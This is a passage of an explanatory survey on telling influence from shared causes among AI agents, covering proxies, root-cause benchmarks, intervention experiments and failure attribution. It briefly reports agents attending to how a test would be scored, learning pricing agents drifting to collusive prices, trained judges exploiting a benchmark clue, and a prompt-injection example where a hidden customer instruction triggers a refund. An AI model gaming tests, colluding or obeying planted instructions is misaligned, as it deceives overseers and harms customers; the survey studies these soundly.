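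This instrument is much weaker evidence than a logged seed. It works only if accounts two steps away affect an agent solely through its direct contacts. But the platform offered agents posts to like and accounts to follow, drawn from recent activity, so an agent could encounter those accounts directly. Homophily is also a problem because an agent that resembles its contacts probably resembles their contacts too. The adjustments remove differences that stay constant and shocks that affect everyone equally. They don't remove the effect of a change to one of the platform's many model variants if similar agents ran on that variant. The record of those models is also unreliable, since the paper names Claude 3.7 as the main model during the study, but Anthropic released it about ten months after the data ends.

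Agents on Chirper.ai plausibly influence one another, since they read and answer each other's posts, but neither study establishes how much of their similarity this influence explains. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), a study of another agent network, more cautiously treats replies as evidence of association, not of causal intent. If such a platform randomly chose which posts to offer each agent and logged those choices, researchers would have a far better way to measure influence.

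### Stand-ins for an unrecorded cause

When a log omits the common cause, it may still contain a *proxy*, a variable that the cause affects. In the retailer's case, a third agent's response to the same passage would be a proxy. Adjusting for a proxy usually removes only part of the confounding. Suppose that $A=U+e_1$ and $B=U+e_2$, where $U$ is the common cause, the agents don't affect each other, and $U$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. A regression of $B$ on $A$ gives a false effect of 0.5. Adding the proxy $W=U+e_3$ reduces it to 0.33, and using eight such proxies reduces it to 0.1.

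Two proxies can do much better if the analyst uses them differently. Let $Z=U+e_4$ be a second proxy, and suppose that $W$ and $Z$ are related to the agents and to each other only through $U$. Then two equations hold, in which $b$ is the effect of A on B and $k$ converts the scale of $W$ into the effect of $U$ on B:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=b\,\mathrm{Var}(A)+k\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,W),$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,B)=b\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,A)+k\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,W).$$

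In the cancellation example these become $0=2b+k$ and $0.5=b+k$, so $b=-0.5$. The proxies recover a link between A and B even though the two are uncorrelated. The retailer could create the proxies by giving each passage to two spare agents with no channel to the others. But one pair of proxies can account for only one hidden cause. If the agents also struggle with orders in two currencies, and the proportions in which this affects them differ from those for the passage, the estimate will be wrong.

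In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), the statisticians Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed using the suspected causes to estimate a substitute for hidden common causes. Suppose an analyst wants to know how the outputs of many agents affect an outcome, such as whether an order fails. Wang and Blei's method, the *deconfounder*, fits a model in which one or more hidden factors account for all the correlation among the outputs, then estimates those factors for each order and adjusts for them. They assumed that no hidden cause affects just one of the outputs and the outcome, since such a cause would not make the outputs correlate.

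Critics, including Alexander D'Amour and Elizabeth Ogburn, replied with counterexamples in which different causal effects produce identical data. With few outputs, the estimated factor is a noisy proxy and leaves some confounding. With very many, the outputs determine the factor almost exactly. Orders with the same factor then have nearly the same average output, so the data contain almost no evidence of what would happen if all the outputs rose together. The critics were right about the general claim, but Wang and Blei answered that the method can still estimate narrower effects, such as the effect of changing a few of many causes, under further conditions.

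A more basic objection to using the deconfounder on systems of agents is that it attributes all the correlation among their outputs to hidden factors. If the agents influence one another, the method will misattribute that influence to a common cause and remove it by adjustment.

### Scores on failures with known causes

Researchers can test these methods on cloud software by injecting a fault into one program and checking whether an algorithm finds it. Many online shops, for example, consist of dozens of *microservices*, small programs that call one another. In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) first tested nine discovery methods on simulated data from known graphs. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method reports. A method that reports 20 links in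 a graph with 20 real ones and gets 10 right scores 0.5.

FCI scored 0.36 to 0.50 on graphs with 10 variables and 0.30 to 0.33 on graphs with 50. Ignoring the direction of the links raised these scores to 0.59–0.76 and 0.46–0.48, so much of the difficulty was in finding the direction. With default settings, no method scored above 0.54 on directed links. The scores were this low even though the data covered every variable in the graph, so there were no hidden causes. Results vary between datasets, and *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) reports a score of 0.923 for PC on one microservice dataset.

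Pham and colleagues then injected faults into three demonstration applications and used 21 methods to rank the services by how likely each was to be the source. The table gives their accuracy scores, averaged over five types of fault. The score is the mean of the success rates for the top one to top five guesses. The last two methods received the exact time of the failure.

| Method | Online Boutique (12 services) | Sock Shop (15) | Train Ticket (64) |
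|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| FCI graph, ranked by PageRank | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| FCI graph, ranked by random walk | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| CIRCA | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Ranking services from an FCI graph was often little better than guessing. BARO, the best method in the table, compares each measurement before and after the failure and looks for the largest change, without building a graph. CIRCA uses a graph but also tests for such changes, and its score on Train Ticket fell to 0.04 when Pham and colleagues gave it a failure time that was 60 seconds late.

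Simple comparisons have their own weaknesses, as Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) show in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*. BARO's first answer was right in 85% of Sock Shop cases in one collection of faults, but only 7% in a second collection from the same application. The second collection also recorded disk activity, and BARO identified the database's disk as the cause in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the real fault. Another method, CausalRCA, failed without an error message when they ran it with a newer version of a software library. It returned the services in the order of the input columns, which the benchmark would have scored as a genuine answer.

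They also tested methods on PetShop, a set of 68 injected faults that Hardt, Orchard and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The PetShop Dataset*. A baseline that ranks services by correlation put the right one first in 64% of cases, averaged over four traffic scenarios. CIRCA, the best of the published methods, did so in 45%.

These benchmarks test whether a method can find where a fault began. That is easier in one respect than finding whether two agents influence each other, because an injected fault is an intervention with a clear before and after, whereas a log of two agents that have always behaved alike contains no such break.

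## Experiments that separate influence from shared causes

An operator who can rerun a system can create such a break instead of waiting for one. She can overwrite A's output and see whether B changes, close the path between them, give them different documents, or move one to another model. Each of these interventions tests a different explanation of their joint behaviour. It is hard to change one thing without disturbing the others, and to run the system often enough to tell an effect from chance.

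### Seeing A err and making it err

Forcing agent A to err would distinguish the two retailers whose error logs match, and the same idea gives a general test for hidden causes. Suppose B does not influence A, and nothing unrecorded affects both. Then B behaves in the same way whether A reaches a state by itself or the operator puts it there:

$$P(B\mid A=a)=P(B\mid do(A=a)).$$

If a hidden cause affects both components, the two sides differ, except in rare cases where the effects cancel. *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables* (Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim, 2017) calls this comparison a *do-see test* and uses it to find hidden causes behind the links between components.

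In a third example, the retailer has both problems. Its index returns a misleading passage for 20% of orders, and its agent B also reads A's reply. When the passage is misleading, B errs 90% of the time if A errs and 80% if A is right. When the passage is sound, B errs 25% of the time if A errs and 5% if A is right. The table gives B's error rate at all three retailers.

| What links the agents | A errs by itself | Operator makes A err | Operator makes A answer correctly |
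|---|---|---|---|
| Shared passage only | 65% | 20% | 20% |
| A influences B only | 65% | 65% | 8.75% |
| Both | 77% | 38% | 20% |

A gap between the first two columns of figures shows that there is a hidden cause, and a gap between the last two shows that A influences B. At the third firm, B errs on 8.75% of the orders that A gets right by itself, so an analyst with only the logs would estimate A's influence at about 68 percentage points, compared with 18 in the experiment.

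The forced errors must resemble the natural ones. If A's own wrong replies cite an outdated policy and the operator's are gibberish, B will treat them differently, and the first two columns will differ even without a hidden cause. The safest replacement is a wrong reply that A gave to the same order in another run, delivered under A's name. The name matters a great deal. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports that relabelling another agent's message as the reader's own earlier answer, without changing its wording, raised the reader's odds of preferring that answer to its rival by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference.

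### Systems with many components

Other components can make the test give a wrong result. Suppose a third agent, C, writes A's instructions. C shares one hidden cause with A and a different one with B, but no hidden cause affects both A and B. A's output is evidence about C's, and knowing something about C's output makes C's two hidden causes dependent, just as knowing that a lamp is dark makes the states of its fuse and bulb dependent. The test would then report a hidden cause of A and B that doesn't exist. Kocaoglu and colleagues avoid this by also fixing every recorded component that feeds directly into A or B, in both halves of the test. If A and B have no direct link, the operator can fix just those components, without forcing A or B, and check whether the outputs of A and B still correlate.

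The experimenter first has to know which components influence which. Forcing one component at a time would take 100 experiments in a system of 100 components, but 14 are enough. Each component gets a different number, written as seven binary digits. For each digit, one experiment forces all the components with a 1 in that place, and another forces all those with a 0. Any two components differ in at least one digit, so for every A and B, some experiment forces A and leaves B free. If B then varies with the random values given to A, A influences B, directly or through other components. An experiment that also forces a component between A and B will miss the influence that passes through it, but other experiments will find the separate steps.

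Once the operator knows the direct links, checking them all for hidden causes takes at most $4d^2$ further experiments, where $d$ is the largest number of links that any component has. If no component has more than three links, 36 experiments are enough for a system of any size.

These counts are more useful for planning than for budgeting. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2017), which published the paper, considered the method mostly of theoretical value because it assumes that an experimenter can force any set of variables and test independence perfectly. In practice, each experiment needs many runs. The method also assumes that influence never runs in a circle, as *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) notes in its summary of earlier work. Agents that answer each other do form a circle, but an operator can usually break it by treating each message as a separate variable.

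### Varying the channel and the inputs together

Most operators know that two agents agree too often, and want to know how much of the agreement comes from a channel between them and how much from shared inputs. A *factorial design* separates the two by running every combination, with the channel open or closed and the inputs shared or private. Suppose the retailer randomly assigns orders to these four arrangements and records how often the agents make the same decision. With private inputs, each agent searches its own index, built from separately written documents. The agreement rates in this example are invented.

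| | Shared inputs | Private inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Channel open | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Channel closed | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Opening the channel raises agreement by 0.10 when the inputs are shared and by 0.05 when they are private, an average of 0.075. Sharing the inputs raises agreement by 0.25 when the channel is open and by 0.20 when it is closed, an average of 0.225. The retailer should therefore start with the index.

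The channel's effect is 0.05 larger with shared inputs than with private ones, and this difference is the *interaction*. It might arise because A's reply influences B more when it fits the passage B has just read. The channel alone adds 0.05, sharing alone adds 0.20, and the remaining 0.05 appears only when both are present, so the retailer can't divide the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.80 between the two causes. An experiment that varies only one factor can't detect an interaction. The comparison of shared and private stores described earlier varied only a channel, and the comparison of shared and private identifiers varied only an input.

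The remaining agreement of 0.50 may have several sources. If each agent approves half of the orders and declines the rest, two unrelated agents would agree half the time, so chance would account for all of it. If the agents choose each of ten refund amounts equally often, chance accounts for only 0.10. The other 0.40 could then come from the shared base model, from orders with an obvious answer, from an input that the retailer forgot to separate (such as the date), or from an unknown channel.

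The retailer should also record how often each agent approves in each arrangement. Two unrelated agents that each approve 80% of orders agree on 68% of them, so a change that merely makes both agents more lenient can look like a new link between them.

### How many runs it takes

To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, an experiment needs about

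$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs in each arm. For 0.80 and 0.70, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. The same reasoning gives about 300 runs in each of the four arrangements for the average effect of the channel, and only 34 for the average effect of the inputs. Detecting the interaction would take about 2,700 in each, or almost 11,000 in total, so few operators will be able to measure an interaction of this size.

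Each run counts as one observation, however many messages it produces, because agents in the same run read and respond to one another, so their posts are not independent evidence. Usman and Williamson (2026) treated 112 matched sets of runs as their sample in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, although the agents had written 35,616 posts.

Many published comparisons are much smaller than these figures require. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two ways for agents to share records of failed attempts. They used 100 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the agent and the customer. One design put a summary of earlier failures into the prompt, another added a warning when the agent repeated a failed action, and a third shared nothing. Each design attempted every task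 twice. The store of failures was empty on the first attempt, so all three designs should have done equally well.

The design with summaries beat the design with warnings by 18 percentage points, although the two should have been equivalent. The gap was statistically significant even after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.012). When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the whole experiment, the design with summaries trailed by 3 points. Across both rounds and all three comparisons, the differences ranged from −3 to +18 points. On the second attempts in the first round, when the store could have helped, all three designs succeeded on 54% of tasks.

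Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero did not make the runs repeatable. The simulated customer's opening message could still vary slightly, and the conversations then diverged.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy consider only the comparison between warnings and no sharing to be strictly equivalent. Its average gap over the two rounds was 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. They point out that seven of ten gains reported for recent multi-agent designs are smaller than 12 points. This is a good reason to repeat those studies but, as they acknowledge, it isn't evidence that the gains are false. The ten gains come from other models and tasks, and the noise varied between settings even in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's own tests.

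The 12-point limit also depends on sample size. The two designs got different results on 58 of 200 paired attempts, so chance alone gives the gap a standard error of 3.8 points ($\sqrt{58}/200$). That accounts for almost the whole width of the interval, so the "noise floor" would fall with more tasks. A gain of 6 points could be convincing in a study with thousands of runs but uninformative in one with a hundred. An operator can estimate the noise in her own system by first comparing two identical arrangements, and can repeat any surprising result before acting on it.

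Running the same tasks in every arrangement removes differences between tasks from the comparison. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy estimate that detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes 388 tasks per arrangement if the arrangements have different tasks, and 249 if they share them.

### Swapping the model

The base model can be a third factor, which doubles the number of arrangements to eight. A good experiment compares three kinds of pair: two copies of model X, two copies of model Y, and one of each. Replacing only B's model and comparing the new pair with the old one is not quite enough, because the new model may be less consistent than the old one.

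Take a single order with the channel closed and the inputs private. Let $p_o$ and $q_o$ be the probabilities that X and Y make decision $o$. Two copies of X agree with probability $\sum p_o^2$, two copies of Y with probability $\sum q_o^2$, and a mixed pair with probability $\sum p_oq_o$. The average for the same-model pairs exceeds the rate for the mixed pair by

$$\frac{\sum p_o^2+\sum q_o^2}{2}-\sum p_oq_o=\frac12\sum_o(p_o-q_o)^2.$$

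The difference in agreement between same-model pairs and mixed pairs measures how much sharing a model adds. It is zero only if X chooses each decision as often as Y does. If same-model pairs agree on 50% of orders and mixed pairs on 35%, sharing a model accounts for 15 percentage points. The other 35 include agreement due to chance, the orders themselves, and whatever X and Y both learned from the same public text, which switching between these two models cannot remove.

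### Parallel populations

In larger groups, an experimenter can start the same population several times and see whether it reaches the same outcome. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with people in the 2006 Music Lab experiment. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with language models. Hashemi and Macy, who also wrote the observational study of Chirper.ai posts, could intervene in this one.

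Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each of 13 models had 17 separate populations, or "worlds". In one world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In eight more, each with 720 agents, the list showed how many earlier agents in that world had recommended each song. In the last eight, the list also showed these counts and was sorted by them.

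The first measure was how far each world's recommendations departed from the independent world's. If $p(i)$ is song $i$'s share of all recommendations in a world and $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ its share in the independent one, the divergence is

$$D=\sum_i p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}.$$

The measure is zero when the shares match. For all 13 models, worlds with visible counts diverged significantly. This alone does not prove that the agents influenced one another, because showing counts also changes the prompt, which can change what every agent prefers.

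Hashemi and colleagues' second measure deals with that problem by calculating how much each song's share differed between pairs of worlds with the same design. The worlds had the same model, songs, instructions and method of assigning personas, so a common cause would have pushed all eight in the same direction. Two random halves of the independent world, where agents saw no counts, gave nearly identical shares. The worlds with visible counts, where small early differences could grow, came to favour different songs. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the sorted worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did.

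In Music Lab, people's choices moved back towards the independent ranking in the second half of 15 of the 16 worlds. The language models' choices did not consistently do so, but the comparison is loose because Music Lab's participants listened to recordings and downloaded songs. More capable models herded less. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did in the sorted worlds, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Stronger models might therefore herd even less on a task this simple. Every population consisted of one model, so these results don't show whether mixing models would slow a cascade.

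### Why each component needs its own coin

Randomising two components removes confounding only if the random choices are independent of each other. Suppose an error by the retailer's agent A raises the complaint rate by 10 points, an error by agent B raises it by 20, and the retailer wants to estimate both effects. If the retailer uses a single coin flip to decide whether to force both errors, complaints rise by 30 points whenever either agent errs, and an analyst who looks at one agent at a time will attribute the whole increase to that agent. With a separate coin flip for each agent, the estimates average 10 and 20. Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore give each forced component its own random variable.

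Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, showed that this mistake can arise without anyone making it deliberately. They simulated two sellers whose pricing algorithms experiment to find the most profitable price. Neither algorithm sees the other's price. If a seller charges $p$ and its rival charges $p'$, its sales are

$$0.48-0.9\,p+0.6\,p'.$$

The competitive price is 0.40, and a single owner of both firms would charge 0.80. Each algorithm scored every possible price by its average profit at that price, plus a bonus if it had seldom tried that price, and always charged the price with the highest score. This rule involves almost no randomness, so when sales contained little noise, the two algorithms tended to try high prices at the same times and low prices at the same times.

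Hansen and colleagues explain the consequence in an online appendix, using a simplified seller that fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. If the rival always charges the same price as the seller, the fitted line is $0.48-0.3p$, where $p$ is that price. Customers seem much less sensitive to the seller's price than they are, because the rival raised its price whenever the seller did. The best price on that line is 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the monopoly price. If the two prices have been uncorrelated, the seller estimates the correct slope, −0.9, and both firms settle at 0.48 / (2 × 0.9 − 0.6) = 0.40.

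The simulations of the actual algorithms followed the same pattern. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 with the noisiest sales and 0.75 with the least noisy. Hansen and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that charged a random price in 1% of rounds and the most profitable price so far in the rest. This small amount of independent randomness broke the correlation, and the median price fell to between 0.41 and 0.42 at every level of noise.

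That randomness has to continue after the start. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied sellers that first charge independent random prices and then repeatedly fit a line to their own past prices and sales. If the sellers start with similar average prices on the same side of the competitive price, their later prices move in the same direction. Their prices therefore become correlated even though the starting prices were not, and the correlation then sustains itself and keeps prices above the competitive level. Baek and colleagues contrast this with two other 2026 papers in which sellers add independent random changes in every period and prices settle at the competitive level.

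An operator who tests live agents can make the same mistake by seeding two random number generators with the same order number, or by randomising only at the start of a long run. Letting the agents randomise for themselves is also risky, since calls that shared an identifier made matching choices even when their prompts asked for independent ones. The operator should draw the numbers outside the agents, separately for each, and keep drawing them throughout the run.

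### When the experiment changes the task

Closing a channel between agents usually removes more than one agent's influence on another. Agents in a debate also get extra turns to think, so comparing their final answers with their first ones mixes the effects of influence and extra thinking. Batra and colleagues therefore gave a control group the same number of turns on the same questions, but showed each agent only its own previous answer. They tested three small models in groups of three copies. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control group. These figures correspond to correlations between the agents' correctness of 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without. When they removed a single message, they replaced it with neutral text of the same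 length to avoid shortening the prompt.

In an experiment by Usman and Williamson, agents that saw a feed of their peers' posts ended up writing slightly more alike than agents that saw only the topic. But the feed also ranked the posts by likes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reading peers from the effect of the ranking. In their other, better-matched comparison, every agent saw one hostile post in each round after the first, either always from the same account or from four accounts in rotation. With exposure held equal, four accounts did not shift opinions reliably more than one. If every agent had instead seen posts from all four accounts in each round, an observer could have mistaken the effect of volume for an effect of coordination.

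Agents may also react to the experiment itself. An agent that notices an implausible reply from a partner may start checking everything, and one that suspects a test may try to do well on it. Many agents in the OpenAI incident apparently paid attention to how their test would be scored. The operator can reduce this problem by sending messages through the same replacement software in every arm, including the arm where it changes nothing. If B behaves differently once the software is in place, even when it changes no messages, the setup itself is altering the behavior the experiment is meant to measure.

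Training is the hardest factor to vary because few operators can retrain a large model even once, but researchers can vary it with small learners. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) did so in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, and showed what an experiment on finished agents can miss. A simple learning program set each agent's prices. Over 40 training runs, they varied whether an agent kept the same rival, could see the rival's prices, and could exchange messages with it. Keeping the same rival raised average profits during training by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels (95% interval 20% to 35%).

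They then froze the agents, let their prices settle and split each run into two branches, one left unchanged and one in which they forced one agent to undercut its rival. Where prices were visible, the rival often cut its own price. In the cases where the rival could detect the cut, a seller that only maximized its profit in each round would have accounted for a third to a half of the response, so that part need not have been punishment. Where prices were hidden, the rival couldn't react, yet keeping the same partner had still raised prices by about as much as it did overall.

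Arslan and colleagues suspect that agents that keep meeting learn from the same run of prices. When one agent tries a high price and earns well, the other also earns well and comes to value whatever it was doing at the time. Only about half of the predictions they tested held, so the mechanism remains uncertain. The result still shows that a do-see test on deployed agents may find no coupling between agents that shaped each other's behaviour during training.

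## Which component caused a failure?

The experiments described so far measure influence over many runs, but after a single failure, an operator usually wants to know which component to fix. Operators commonly ask a language model to read the transcript and name what caused the failure. Critics reply that establishing a cause requires changing the suspected step, rerunning the system from that point and seeing a different result. This test gives much better evidence than reading the transcript, but it can still identify the wrong component when several fail for one shared reason.

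### Finding the decisive error by reading

Research on this task grew out of Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It has 184 transcripts of failed runs by groups of agents. Labels identify the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another made the decisive error at step 16, when it compared two rankings and overlooked a film. The wrong answer appeared at step 19, when the group counted five shared films instead of six.

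This definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the judges in the original study only read the transcript. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of them found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. Deng and colleagues repeated the original methods with three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) and added their own method, DeFA. DeFA maps which steps used which earlier content, then traces the sources and effects of each suspicious step. The table gives the range across the three models.

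| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Exact step, 300 transcripts from Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything at once | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Judge one step at a time | 22–27% | 66–72% |
| Halve the transcript repeatedly | 32–38% | 64–70% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |

When these models read everything at once, they are hardly more accurate than models were in 2025, so most of the progress on the original benchmark has come from better ways of organising the reading.

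### Why the newer benchmark is easier

The second column comes from *Who&When Pro* (2026), the successor to the original benchmark. Its builders replayed each of a set of successful runs exactly up to some step, then injected an error there. This produced 12,326 failures, and the builders know which step caused each one because they injected the error at that step.

Injecting an error can also leave traces that reveal which step contains it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone and cannot check it against the rest of the run. The classifier found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent system, ALFAgent, and in 95% of runs of another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 could read entire ALFAgent transcripts, but found the error in only 56% to 59% of them.

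In ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning also stops after the injected error, so a rule that always picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. The injection is a common cause of the error and the end of the reasoning, so a judge can use where the reasoning ends to locate the error without working out why the run failed. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels used this clue. They scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9 percentage points.

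The highest published figures should therefore be read with care. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also scores each entry mainly by its own wording. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the benchmark's 6,257 text transcripts, but in only 27.1% of cases when retrained on 218 natural failures. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because there was much less training data for natural failures and each run had about 27 candidate steps instead of 6. But Xu and Gao found a similar pattern in a benchmark that contains both injected and natural failures. Their word classifier found 66% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The injected and natural failures also came from different kinds of task, so injection may not explain the whole difference.

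Both benchmarks require the judge to answer with an agent and a step, which is a further limitation for systems with shared inputs. If an outdated document in the index misled several agents, the judge cannot name the document as the cause.

### Trying the correction

Some methods described as interventions rely at least partly on a model to predict what the intervention would do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have a model write a corrected transcript and predict the result. Bonagiri and colleagues replace a step and rerun what follows if they have software that can execute it. Otherwise, they ask a model to predict the outcome. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but only the 201 repairs to computer programs came from reruns. The other 354 depend on a model's prediction.

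In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested every proposed correction by running it. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed consistently. Each of 13 models read the failed runs, chose a step in each and proposed one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue. They did this five times for each correction. They also ran a placebo, in which they put the agent's own action through the same procedure. The score is the success rate with the correction minus the rate with the placebo.

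The placebo matters because agents often do better on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points over its placebo, though the test was too small to show that it was better than the other twelve models.

Their results also suggest that not every failure has a single decisive step. In one run the agent had sent an incomplete email to a customer at step 43. Nine models rewrote that email, and each correction succeeded in four or five of five continuations. Three others changed step 34 so that the agent looked up an order. Two of those corrections each succeeded in three of five continuations, while the placebo at that step never succeeded. A benchmark that labels one step per failure would have marked one of these groups wrong. GPT-6 Astra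 came eighth by successful repairs, but it would have come first if Canale and Soulis had scored models by how often they chose the same step as most other models.

A repair can succeed without removing the original cause. An agent that has read a false document may still finish its task if someone replaces its next action with the right one, but the document will mislead the next agent that reads it.

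### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes a method that needs no correction. It asks how often the run would still have failed if the agent had made one decision again. For a run that ended badly, the procedure for step $k$ is as follows:

1. Rebuild everything the agent had in front of it at step $k$, including its instructions, tools and message history.
2. Keep all the earlier actions as they were.
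3. Have the same model choose its action at step $k$ again, from the same context.
4. Let the agent continue to the end, making every later decision afresh.
5. Repeat this many times, and count how many of the new runs end badly.

The effect of step $k$ is the fall in the failure rate from the observed run, whose rate counts as 1:

$$e_k = 1-P(\text{bad}\mid do(\text{resample step }k)).$$

A language model's choices are partly random, so the result is a proportion with a confidence interval. The method can also force a chosen action, change what a tool returned, edit the history, or switch to another model from step $k$ onwards.

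Resampling a step can have a large effect even if that step did not cause the failure. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the request, pays the refund and sends the customer a confirmation. Suppose it would refuse 60% of the time if it made the decision again. Resampling the decision then prevents the refund in 60% of runs, but so does resampling the harmless lookup, because the agent goes on to make the decision again. Resampling the payment or the confirmation, which both come after the decision, does not prevent the refund in any run.

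Shah therefore blames the *latest* step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. Here that step is the decision, because the outcome is settled afterwards. This rule is sensible for a chain of decisions, but the step it identifies can depend on the number of reruns. If resampling a late step rescues 4% of runs, there is a 44% chance that 20 reruns will include no rescue, and Shah would then blame an earlier step.

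Some failures need two mistakes. Shah divides responsibility for these using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that gives each player the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. In his test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Judging by his figures, each step goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling one step while the other stays wrong therefore lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but resampling both steps lowers the rate by only 0.91. The exact Shapley values split this 0.91 equally, giving 0.455 for each step. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

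Shah validated the method only with that test and a simpler one, in which it correctly picked the middle step of three. Both used small artificial models with a known answer. This is a reasonable first check, but neither model had a cause that acted on several steps at once, and Shah does not report the method's accuracy on real agent failures.

### Three votes and one document

Suppose the retailer has three copies of agent A vote on whether to accept a return. The index gives all three the outdated policy, and all three wrongly vote to accept. If an engineer corrects any one vote, the result is still two to one for accepting, so a test that corrects one agent at a time gives each agent a score of zero. Correcting the outdated policy document fixes all three votes.

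For failures with several causes, Wang and colleagues define the responsible step as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. That definition can't single out any of the three agents here, because correcting any one of them doesn't reduce the failure.

Shapley values can deal with this case if the document is one of the players. We correct the document and the three agents one at a time, in a random order, and give the credit to whichever correction first makes the result right. Of the 24 possible orders, the document gets the credit in the 12 where it comes first or second. Each agent gets the credit in only 4, where it comes second and another agent came first.

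| | Result if corrected alone | Shapley value, document included | Shapley value, document left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Right | 1/2 | Not a player |
| Each agent | Still wrong | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the document is not included as a player, the method divides all the blame equally among three agents that made the same mistake for the same reason. The arithmetic is correct and the values add up to 1, so a reader can't tell from the output that a player is missing.

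Shapley values also depend on which components are counted as players. Suppose a better base model would have noticed that the policy was out of date, and the engineer adds the base model as a fifth player. The document and the base model then get 0.35 each, and each agent gets 0.10. The document's share has fallen from 0.50, although its role in the failure is the same. Shapley values are therefore a poor guide to how much a component matters in itself. For repairs, it is more useful to know that correcting the document alone is enough.

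Causal Agent Replay has a different problem here, because it resamples decisions instead of correcting them. Suppose the agents vote in turn without seeing each other's votes, and each errs 80% of the time when it reads the outdated policy, as in the original example. Resampling the first vote also resamples the other two, and the majority is right 10.4% of the time. Resampling the second leaves the first vote wrong, so the majority is right only if both remaining votes are, which happens 4% of the time. Resampling the third never helps. With enough reruns, the point-of-commitment rule therefore identifies whichever agent voted second as the cause, so a different voting order could change the result.

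Shapley values based on resampling would at least give the engineer a reason to look for a cause outside the agents' decisions. They add up to the effect of resampling all three votes, which is only 0.104, or about 0.035 per agent, so the run would probably still fail if all three agents voted again.

She then has to change the shared input for every agent that reads it. Replacing only the passage that the first agent received would correct one vote, because the other two agents would search the index again and find the old policy. Replacing the old policy in the index would make the majority right 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.4% in reruns that kept the old policy.

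Results from Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that failures caused by what agents read are common. Their repair rate was lowest, at 21.9%, on a set of questions that require web searches. They attribute many of the remaining failures to gaps in the search results, which changing a single step could not fix. However, they studied single agents with missing documents, not groups of agents with a misleading one.

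### Patterns that come from the benchmark

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who only reads the transcript of a finished run can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the system to a point in the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue.

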